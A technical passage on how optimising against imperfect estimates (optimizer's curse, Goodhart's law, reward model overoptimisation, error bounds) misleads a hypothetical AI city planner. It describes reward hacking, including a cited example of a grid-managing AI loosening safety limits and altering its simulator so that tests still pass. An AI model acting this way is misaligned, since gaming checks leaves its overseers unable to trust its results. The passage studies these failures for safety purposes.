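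They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and comparing that average with a threshold such as 1%. If one record often supplies a fifth of all the weight, the estimate depends too heavily on chance. In their example, this check detected the problem in small samples, but they also construct a case in which it fails.

The same failure occurs in the flood example. If 5,000 records contain no disaster, every weight is about 0.99. The effective sample size is 5,000, the average weight is close to 1, and the largest weight is 0.02% of the total. All three checks pass, but the estimated loss is still zero. The planner can notice the gap only by asking which serious outcomes the new policy makes more likely and counting how often each appears in the data.

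The builder should also check whether the old policy ever took the new policy's actions in similar situations. Suppose the new policy makes a single decision, with a 20% chance of building a metro, and no past government ever built one. The weights then average 0.8 instead of 1, which reveals the gap unless the builder self-normalises them. If the remaining 80% contributes 48 points to the estimate and totals lie between 0 and 100, the policy could be worth anything from 48 to 68. Reweighting can't narrow that range, so the planner would need a trial of the metro or a model it trusts to predict the results.

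Overlap can be poor even when every action appears in the data. If the data come from a 50/50 choice between two actions each year, a policy that never randomizes will match only about 1 in 1,024 ten-year records. Over 459 years, the data would almost certainly contain no match.

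## Choosing the option with the highest estimate

Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias into a planner's decisions. That estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimate for each option is right on average.

### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Suppose 1,000 policies are each worth exactly 60, and the planner's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each estimate is unbiased and has a 95% chance of being within the planner's tolerance of 1. But the highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest estimate averages 60 + 0.5 × 3.24, or about 61.6, which is 1.6 points more than the chosen policy is worth.

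*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name and showed that the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. The gap grows slowly with the number of options, averaging 2.5 standard deviations of the error for 100 equally good options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. It shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. With three equally good options, it averages 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 if they are three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation.

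If all the options are equally good, the chosen one turns out worse than its estimate, but the planner loses nothing by choosing it. The planner can lose a lot if it measures some options less accurately than others, because a wide search favours options that are hard to measure. Suppose it adds a policy worth 61 that it can measure exactly. The highest of the 1,000 noisy estimates is almost always above 61, so the planner picks a policy worth 60 instead.

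Several remedies help:

- **Use the same random events for every policy.** If this gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, the winner's estimate is only about 0.5 too high.
- **Score the winner again with fresh rollouts.** The new estimate is unbiased because it played no part in the choice. This corrects the planner's expectations, but the planner may still have picked the wrong policy.
- **Shrink noisy estimates towards a prior.** Smith and Winkler recommend this Bayesian correction. Suppose the planner assumes that true values average 60 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the errors. It then moves every noisy estimate halfway back to 60. The leading noisy policy drops from 61.6 to 60.8, and the policy worth 61 wins. The correction works only as well as the planner's assumptions about the spread of the values and errors.

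### The same bias in learned values

Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, makes this kind of choice at every step of training. It learns a prediction Q(s, a) of the discounted welfare that follows if the planner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The training target is

r(s) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum picks the action with the highest prediction in the next state. If three actions are equally good and their predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum is about 0.42 too high on average.

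Bootstrapping then passes this bias back from year to year. If new errors of the same size arise in every round of training, the bias b settles at about 42 points, the solution to b = 0.99 × (b + 0.42). A city worth 60 would appear to be worth 102, although the highest possible value is 100. Keeping the bias below 1 point would require errors with a standard deviation of about 0.012.

Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, published in 2010, trains two sets of predictions on separate data. It picks the action with one set and scores it with the other. The errors in the scores don't affect the choice, so they average out. But the target can be slightly too low, because the chosen action is sometimes not the best one. If the choice is wrong a tenth of the time and each mistake loses 1 point, the target is 0.1 points too low. Over many years this error can also build up, to about 10 points.

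The method removes only errors that differ between the two sets. If both are based on a simulator that exaggerates the benefits of buses, both will overestimate those benefits, and scoring the choice with the second set will not reveal the mistake.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one form of Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms in 2018:

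- **Regressional.** The measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so choosing the highest measure partly selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and describes this form as the easiest to overcome, using Bayesian methods.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation leads to situations where the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down. The value head described earlier, which was trained only on smaller cities, could fail in this way.
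- **Causal.** The measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. If past governments ran more buses in rich neighbourhoods, where residents were healthier anyway, a simulator trained on those records may credit the buses. The planner then buys buses that improve nobody's health.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents game the measure, in the summary given by *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). Residents who learn how survey answers affect the budget could exaggerate their needs.

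Approximation errors alone can cause regressional, extremal and causal failures. An adversarial failure also requires an agent with its own goal, although a crude approximation gives that agent more to exploit.

### Why the tails of the error matter

Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that score is real. If values and errors both average zero, it is

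E[ value | estimate ] = estimate × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the chosen policy's true value is about 2.3. Without estimation errors, the search would have found a policy worth 3.2. But searching more policies still helps, because the highest-scoring of a million policies scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

Rare, large errors change this completely. Suppose the estimates are exact except for one policy in 10,000, where a flaw adds at least 50 points to the estimate. The flaws vary so much in size that the policy with the largest one is always chosen. The table gives the average true value of the chosen policy, on a scale where a random policy is worth 0.

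| Policies searched | Chance that the search finds a flaw | True value if flawed policies are otherwise ordinary | True value if flawed policies are worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 | −10.0 |

A small search for the policy with the highest estimate is useful, but a large one is useless or harmful. Testing 1,000 random policies would give little warning of this, because 90% of such tests would include no flawed policies and so would show perfect estimates.

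### What the theorems prove

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this problem for several families of distributions. They treat an estimate as the true value plus an error, and model optimisation as keeping only the options with the highest estimates. In these cases the error is independent of the value:

| True value | Error | Result as selection becomes stricter |
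|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The expected value stops rising |
| Normal | Normal | The expected value keeps rising, although its correlation with the estimate slowly falls to zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The expected value rises, then falls back to that of a random choice |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The estimate tracks the value almost perfectly |
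| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The estimate and the value become negatively correlated among the top options |

Under a power law, very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. An error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. Suppose the planner keeps only options with estimates above 10, and the density of errors of size x falls as x^(−3.5). An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to qualify, and its estimate averages 16 if it does. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its estimate averages 16.7. Among the options that qualify, the worst therefore have the highest estimates on average.

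El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if errors have heavy tails, selecting a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between estimate and value. At a correlation of 0.99 this limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is only a rough guide. In their own example with two power laws, it is about 0.4%, but selection became counterproductive only at about the top one in 4 million.

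They also prove that selection can be disastrous if the error depends on the value. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the chosen option falls without limit. Unbiased estimates with a known variance are therefore not enough to make a search safe.

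Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two more cases of dependence. If values and errors are jointly normal and values vary more than errors, the expected value keeps rising with the estimate, whatever the correlation between value and error. This can fail when errors vary more than values. If values have a standard deviation of 1, errors have one of 2 and their correlation is −0.75, then by the same formula the expected value falls by 0.25 for every extra point on the estimate. A builder could notice this in a modest random sample, because estimates and values would be negatively correlated across the whole range of estimates.

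In the other case, values follow an exponential distribution, errors follow a power law, and large errors tend to occur where the value is low. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value falls to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster if the error's tail is lighter, so the tail alone doesn't determine the damage. Among options with estimates above 100, the expected value is about 0.0001 if the density of errors falls as x^(−3) and about 0.000001 if it falls as x^(−4), compared with 1 for a random option.

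The city planner's totals lie between 0 and 100, so its errors can't have infinitely long tails, but they can still do harm even if its estimates are capped at 100. With that cap, a policy worth 95 can be overestimated by at most 5 points, while a policy worth 10 can be overestimated by 90. This dependence of the error on the policy's true value is dangerous because the largest overestimates can occur only for the worst policies.

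### Is harm the default?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from these theorems. They argue that training always leaves some error, that nobody can write down exactly what people want, and that the tail of the resulting gap is therefore unknowable. Because the gap can grow in many directions that the measure doesn't constrain, they call harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They want a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where harm begins.

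The theorems do not establish this default. Maier and colleagues write that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. But in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's normal case, selection keeps helping even if the errors are as large as the values. In their exponential case, the error has the heavier tail, yet the expected value levels off rather than falling. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only specific families of distributions. Their evidence that training leaves errors is also little help in judging how often those errors are extreme.

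The claim that the tail of the error distribution is unknowable is stronger for specification error than for estimation error. The city planner has a formula for its stated objective, so the builder can compare a value head's predictions with fresh rollouts and measure at least part of the distribution of estimation error. Rare flaws are still easy to miss, as the example of one policy in 10,000 shows. The argument is a good reason to distrust a search far wider than the builder's tests, but it doesn't show that such a search will usually do harm.

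### Experiments with learned rewards

Gao and colleagues measured how optimisation makes an estimate diverge from the truth in language models. They used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, treating its scores as the truth and using it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each one, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept.

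The estimated score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the true gain was approximately

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. Independent normal errors would have let the true score keep rising, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failures.

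*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in d fitted the results about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with newer models to find out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores. The reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true gain.

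This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results are therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for either exact formula. Finding the peak required the true scores, which a builder usually doesn't have.

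Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why more data helps so little. If true scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Optimising beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM) does not raise the limit at all. In this model, over-optimisation does no harm if the reward model gives the correct Bayesian average for every answer, because its scores are then right on average for whichever answer the policy picks. The decline in experiments therefore comes from reward models that fall short of this ideal.

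More optimisation can also keep helping throughout the range that researchers test, as longer imagined rollouts did in the robot experiments described earlier. Performance could still decline beyond that range.

A hand-written measure can fail more severely. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. The measure rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell mainly because long responses filled the 256-token limit and left no room for the answer. This was specification error, because the program calculated the measure exactly. Gao's and Aouad's experiments are closer to the city planner's value head, since their reward models imperfectly estimated a score that the researchers could calculate.

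### Which errors a search can find

A search can exploit some of the planner's approximations more than others. Averages of many fresh rollouts have nearly normal errors, so the optimizer's curse is small and the planner can detect it with fresh samples. Errors that stay the same each time the planner evaluates a policy are more dangerous.

| Approximation | What a wide search tends to find | What would reveal the error |
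|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts and fresh panels | Policies with slightly lucky estimates | New samples |
| One fixed panel | Policies that suit the panel's members | A new panel |
| Short horizon | Policies that postpone harm | Longer rollouts |
| Value head | States unlike the training data with inflated predictions | Long rollouts from those states |
| Unclipped importance weights | Policies that give a few lucky records enormous weights | A separate set of records |
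| Clipped importance weights | Policies whose disasters are rare in the data | A count of serious outcomes in the data |
| Simulator | Policies that work only in the simulation | Evidence from the real city |

Sampling error that would otherwise be small can become large when a planner searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose the planner scores every policy on the same 18,445 residents and can direct services to individual addresses. It could raise those residents' utility to 1 and leave everyone else's at 0.5. The policy's estimated value would be 100, but its true value would be about 51. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the policy doesn't depend on who is in the sample.

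Clipping weights can make a harmful option look beneficial. In the flood example, cutting spending on defences causes an expected loss of 1 point, but the clipped estimate of that loss is 0.1. If the savings are worth 0.5 points elsewhere, the cut has an estimated net gain of 0.4 points when it actually has an expected net loss of 0.5. A search over many budgets will tend to select cuts of this kind because their estimates include the full benefit but leave out most of the expected loss.

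El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar failure caused by one wrong number. A recommendation algorithm showed content to a user whose tastes drifted towards what they had already seen, and the wrong number made the simulator greatly underestimate this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, simulated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest simulated score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best version had a true score of 56,539. Rerunning the simulator would not have revealed the error, because it would have returned the same scores each time.

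## Proving an error bound and reading what it covers

A *uniform error bound* guarantees that the estimation error is small for every policy the planner considers. If the builder can prove such a bound, the planner can safely pick the policy with the highest estimate, because a search can exploit an estimate only to the extent that it is wrong. A bound on the average error across policies is much easier to prove, but the search may still pick a policy whose error is much larger than average.

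### Why the loss is at most 2ε

Let J(π) be a policy's value under the stated objective and Ĵ(π) its estimate, and suppose the two differ by at most ε for every policy on the planner's list. Call the best policy on the list b and the policy with the highest estimate c. Then

J(b) ≤ Ĵ(b) + ε ≤ Ĵ(c) + ε ≤ J(c) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because c has the highest estimate. The planner's *regret*, the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen one, is therefore at most 2ε. This limit holds whatever the length of the list or the shape of the error distribution, because no error can exceed ε.

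The loss can reach this limit. With ε = 1, a policy worth 60 and a policy worth 58 could both have an estimate of 59, so the planner could choose the worse one and lose 2 points. Singh and Yee's bound for value heads is much larger because it allows the same mistake to recur every year, whereas here the planner chooses a whole policy once. Truncation adds less to the regret than sampling error does because it can only lower an estimate. Cutting the sum off at 459 years therefore adds at most 1 point, not 2.

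A uniform bound still allows the planner to rank two policies with similar values wrongly. Ruling out every wrong ranking would require much stricter conditions, according to theorems by Joar Skalse and colleagues that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. They call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. If the planner can assign any probabilities to its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. If the planner must choose from a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs exist under mild conditions. The paper proves a similar impossibility result for imperfect simulators, but finds no corresponding positive result for finite lists.

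### Covering many policies at once

Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 rollouts to estimate one policy to within 1 point with 95% confidence. With 1,000 policies, a 5% chance of failure for each would make about 50 bad estimates likely. The builder can instead allow each policy a failure probability of 0.005%. The chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5%. The number of rollouts per policy is then

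5,000 × ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) = 52,984, rounded up

Covering 1,000 policies therefore takes less than three times as many rollouts per policy as covering one. The planner can use the same random events for all of them, because the sum of the failure chances limits the chance of any failure, even if the failures are correlated. If simulating one resident for one year takes a billionth of a second, the whole comparison takes about 280 days on one machine, or under seven hours on 1,000.

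The number of rollouts needed per policy grows so slowly with the number of policies that the list can be enormous. If a budget formula has 20 settings with 1,000 possible values each, there are 10^60 policies, and about 709,000 rollouts per policy are enough for the error bound to cover them all. The planner doesn't have to evaluate every policy. If a search finds one whose estimate is within 0.5 of the highest, the regret rises by at most 0.5.

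Highly flexible policies need far more rollouts. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the planner would need about 5 × 10^13 rollouts for each policy it evaluates. The same calculation shows why a planner can exploit a fixed panel of residents. If it can choose which of a million addresses to favour, it has 2^1,000,000 possible policies, and the panel would need about 3.5 billion people, while the city has only one million.

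### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose the estimates are exact for 999 of 1,000 policies, and the last policy is worth 0 but has an estimate of 100. The average error is 0.1, a tenth of the planner's tolerance. The planner still picks the last policy, because its estimate is the highest possible. If the best policy is worth 70, the regret is 70.

A low enough average error would rule this out. If the builder tests all 1,000 policies equally often and finds an average error below 0.001, no single error can reach 1. But for the list of 10^60 budget formulas, the average would have to be below 10^−60 to give the same guarantee.

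*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a version of this failure for best-of-n sampling. In its construction, the reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer, so best-of-n picks that answer whenever it is among the n that the language model writes. If m is the reward model's mean squared error over the language model's answers before selection, the bad answer's score can be too high by √(nm), up to a maximum of 1. With m = 0.0001, the overestimate can be 0.1 for n = 100 and 1 for n = 10,000. m can stay this small because an answer that turns up once in 10,000 draws adds only a ten-thousandth of its squared error to the average.

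Win rate, a common measure of success, can be high even when regret is large. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the chosen answer outscores a random answer with probability n/(n + 1), or 99.99% for n = 10,000, even though regret can grow roughly in proportion to √(nm). The reward model scores both answers, so its mistakes affect the win rate.

To turn an average error into a bound on regret, the builder also has to know how well the test data cover the policies the search could choose. In the first example, the bad policy has a weight of 1/1,000 in the tests and 1 in the planner. Multiplying the average error of 0.1 by the ratio of these weights, 1,000, gives the actual error of 100. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for training a model on an imperfect reward. The bound combines the variance of the reward error on the sampled data with a coverage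 factor. That factor can be infinite and depends on the true reward, which the builder doesn't know, so the paper has to assume a set of rewards that includes the true one.

### A guarantee for an AI government

Berdoz and Wattenhofer give the fullest guarantee for a planner with this type of objective. They call a policy *probably approximately aligned* if, from any given state, its expected discounted social welfare has at least a chosen probability of being within a chosen loss L of the best possible. The definition compares the policy with every possible policy, not just those on a fixed list, so the guarantee also has to cover the search.

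Their planner uses sparse sampling with two changes: the simulator may be imperfect, and a panel of residents scores the simulated states.

The proof first bounds the error in the planner's estimate of one action's value. The earlier sampling lemma bounds the error from the panel, standard inequalities bound the error from the random draws, and a further lemma bounds the error from the simulator. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, applying the 2ε argument to each year's choice shows that the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For the city planner, keeping the total loss to at most 1 requires every estimate to be within 0.005. Random draws can occasionally produce a larger error, so the proof counts these failures only over a limited number of years and adds the largest possible loss from all later years.

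The theorem also requires an accurate simulator. Let d be the largest KL divergence of the simulator's next-year probabilities from the real ones, over all states and actions. With utilities between 0 and 1, a suitable policy exists if

d < L² (1 − γ)^6 / 8

For the city planner, with L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.25 × 10^−13.

The sixth power in the condition comes from squaring a bound on the loss. A divergence of d can shift the average of any quantity by up to √(2d) times that quantity's range, and the range of a discounted total is 1/(1 − γ). Errors from successive simulated years multiply this shift by another 1/(1 − γ), and acting on the result every year multiplies it by 2/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most 2√(2d)/(1 − γ)³. The constant √(2d) is twice as large as it needs to be, but using the sharper value would raise the limit only to 5 × 10^−13.

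No realistic forecast comes close to such a small divergence. If an event has a 50% chance each year, the simulator's probability must be accurate to within about 0.000025 percentage points. Estimating it that precisely from records would take around 4 trillion years of data. If a million residents face independent 50% chances and the simulator makes the same error for each, the permitted error is a thousand times smaller. If the simulator gives zero probability to anything that could happen, the divergence is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

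The planner would be impractical even with a perfect simulator. With three actions, the theorem's settings require a lookahead of at least 1,124 years and a tree of more than 10^21,000 simulated states. The panel formula gives 999,999.998 people, so every resident would have to judge the simulated states. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call this planner "computable" because the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of possible states. That is an achievement for a city with infinitely many possible states, but it doesn't keep the computation small enough to run.

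They doubt that such a planner could be a primary tool for social decisions, because it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". Measuring the simulator's divergence exactly requires the true model, so they suggest using a conservative estimate. They also acknowledge that their sample sizes are poor when γ is close to 1 or the objective is not a plain average. A shorter outlook helps, but not enough, because with γ = 0.9 and the same tolerance of 1% of the range, the limit on d is still only 1.25 × 10^−9.

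The theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed utilities, so its guarantee covers later generations only if they value states the same way today's residents do.

### Blocking actions instead of choosing them

Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore propose a weaker use for the same estimates. Some other system, such as a language model, makes the decisions, and the planner blocks any action it cannot verify as safe. An action is safe if following the best possible policy afterwards would still achieve expected welfare of at least ω, a minimum the builder sets.

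The planner approves an action if its estimated value is at least γω + 1 + α. The 1 allows for the welfare of the coming year, which might be high even if the future is ruined, and α is a margin for estimation error. If the other system would choose clinics, buses and savings with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the planner blocks savings, the first two probabilities should rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. (The printed formula divides by 0.2 instead of 0.8, apparently by mistake.)

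The method is valid for any simulator, because a worse simulator only requires a larger margin. Suppose the builder sets ω to 40. If the simulator's yearly probabilities could be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, this error alone adds 20 points to the margin, and an action needs an estimate of at least 60.6. With an error of 0.3 percentage points, the required estimate exceeds 100, so the planner blocks every action. This accuracy requirement is about 10,000 times more lenient than the condition for a near-optimal policy.

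The amount of computation required remains an obstacle. The planner's estimate leaves out all welfare beyond its horizon, and the margin must also allow for that omission. With ω at 40, no action can pass unless the planner looks at least 121 years ahead, even if the simulator and the samples are perfect. A tree of that depth with three actions at each step ends in more than 10^57 states. A practical version would need a way to prove, with less computation, that an action keeps a good future possible.

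A safe policy can also be a bad one, because the definition rules out irreversible harm but does not require the system ever to choose the better programme. In the earlier example of programmes A and B, the city could still switch to A after a year of B and reach 100, so B passes the test every year. A system that always chose B would therefore be safe by this definition while delivering a total welfare of 1.

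If no action passes the test, the system stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that society is probably not in a destructive state at that point, since the earlier actions passed. But a city without a budget can deteriorate quickly, so someone else has to be ready to take over.

### Errors in the objective itself

None of these bounds covers specification error. If the stated objective were within η of what people want for every policy, the 2ε argument would extend to bound total regret by 2(ε + η). *STARC* (2023) measures this kind of gap with a family of distances between reward functions. These distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. But to calculate the distance, the builder would have to write down the reward function that people want.

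*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which slightly confusing a means with an end leads to severe misalignment. The city planner could fail in the same way. Suppose its designers know that savings help in emergencies, so they add a bonus of 0.01 points a year for each year's budget held in savings. If savings grow by 2% a year, one year's budget left untouched earns a discounted bonus of about 89 points over 459 years. The planner would then hoard the money unless spending it could raise welfare by more than that.

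*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that some distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true goal. It builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. The argument is a good reason to expect distortion, but it doesn't imply the distortion will be catastrophic.

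In March 2026 a theorem addressed catastrophe directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment completely and finds the policy with the highest expected score. The score depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it in advance without knowing the environment. They compare the agent's performance, measured by what the designer really wants, with two baselines:

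- **A policy chosen without any information.** A robot controlled by a randomly initialised network probably just falls over, which is useless but harmless.
- **A random objective pursued with full knowledge.** A highly capable robot would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which would probably be far worse.

A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

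information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first coin's chance of heads is the threshold, and the second's is slightly above the random objective's expected performance. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these probabilities.

The simplest case in the paper explains the factor 1/p. Suppose outcomes are safe or unsafe at random and fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the objective has to score a safe outcome highest in nearly every group.

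The theorem is most convincing as an explanation of why extra capability can be dangerous. An agent does little harm if it can't reach the strange outcomes that its objective scores highly, but a more capable agent with the same objective can reach them. In the paper's example, an AI system that manages a power grid is scored on outages and simulation tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every trick like them in advance.

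Whether the objective needs an impossibly large amount of information depends on numbers nobody knows. If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's chance of heads is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective then needs about 4 billion bits, which a million residents could in principle supply by each answering 4,000 yes-or-no questions. Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for a coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, partly because describing a single future in full might take terabytes. But pointing to an acceptable future takes much less information than describing one in full, unless acceptable futures are almost unimaginably rare.

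The theorem's strongest assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that people like a city with 700,000 healthy residents would not help predict whether they like one with 700,001. Real preferences have far more structure, and a short formula such as average welfare can score every possible city, though the scores may be wrong.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and everything in a cluster has the same value. They argue that clusters may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if attainability varies within clusters, the requirement can fall sharply. For example, if each outcome has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, a cluster of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least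 one attainable outcome, so the factor 1/p drops from 1,000 to about 1.6.

The result also doesn't cover cases where the designer keeps correcting the objective as the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising remedy but leave its analysis to future work. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to AI systems that stop learning before deployment, since these don't explicitly optimise an objective while in use.

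A third theorem concerns agents with limited capability. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and prove that with any positive amount of information, some objective and penalty strength will beat those policies on average. The only other condition is that some of those policies may turn out better than others. The theorem guarantees only some improvement, which could be tiny, though they describe the outcomes as valuable. It also doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

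### Which bounds a builder can use

Some proven bounds fail in practice because their assumptions don't hold. The Verifier–Goodharting Floor in *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026), which covers AI systems trained on the scores of an imperfect checker, is easy to misread as unconditional. If the outcomes according to the checker have a KL divergence of at most ε from the real ones, and rewards lie between −C and C, the average reward is wrong by at most C√(2ε). Measured from the midpoint of the city's scale, C is 50, so a divergence of 0.0002 would guarantee an error of at most 1 point. But Ding and Wang assume the limit on the divergence. The builder would have to establish it for the policy that the search selects, which may lead to outcomes no one has checked. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's main guarantee has the same weakness, since no one could show that a city simulator meets its condition.

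Other bounds are true but too wide to be useful. Singh and Yee's bound, for example, allows a loss of almost the whole range even when the value head is accurate.

Bounds are most informative for errors that the builder controls. With 52,984 rollouts for each of 1,000 listed policies and a horizon of 459 years, regret inside the simulator is at most 3 points, 2 from sampling and 1 from truncation. If the simulator's yearly probabilities could be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the bound for the real city rises to about 20 points. Two estimates must differ by more than the relevant bound before their order is certain. Maintaining the city's water pipes is worth about 10 points more than neglecting them, so that ranking is reliable in the simulated city but not in the real one.

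## Limiting the search when the bound is too weak

When a uniform bound is too wide to be useful, the builder can limit how hard the planner searches. Most methods for this start from a *baseline*, a known way of choosing plans that the builder has used to test the estimate. For the city, it could be a model that generates budgets like those of past governments. An estimate that is accurate on average under the baseline can still be badly wrong for rare plans. But if the planner picks those plans only slightly more often than the baseline does, the average error stays small.

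### From an average error to a limit

Let e(x) be the estimate for plan x minus its true value. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the baseline picks the plan, and p(x) the probability that the planner picks it. The plan's importance weight is then w(x) = p(x)/p₀(x). If the baseline could pick every plan that the planner might pick, the planner's average error is

E_p [ e ] = E_p₀ [ w e ] ≤ √( E_p₀ [ w² ] ) × √( E_p₀ [ e² ] )

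The bound comes from applying importance sampling and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. The error that a search can exploit is therefore at most the root-mean-square error under the baseline times the square root of the mean squared importance weight.

Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.5 points. If the planner picks at random from the baseline's top 1% of plans, ranked by estimate, each of those plans has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0. The mean squared weight is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so the bound is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. Picking from the top 0.1% raises the bound to 15.8 points. To stay within the tolerance of 1 point, the planner would have to pick from the top 25%.

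The true error can be as large as the bound. For example, if the estimates are 5 points too high for every plan in the top 1% and exact for the rest, the root-mean-square error is 0.5. The same inequality gives the earlier limit of √(nm) for best-of-n sampling with a mean squared error of m. Drawing n answers can't make any answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared weight is at most n.

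The bound becomes useless if the planner departs from the baseline a little every year. The earlier policy, which chooses clinics 60% of the time, has a mean squared weight of about 66 million over 459 years, so its bound is about 4,000 points on a 100-point scale. If the planner instead draws complete 459-year plans from the baseline and picks one from the top 1%, the bound stays at 5 points.

### Picking at random from the best plans

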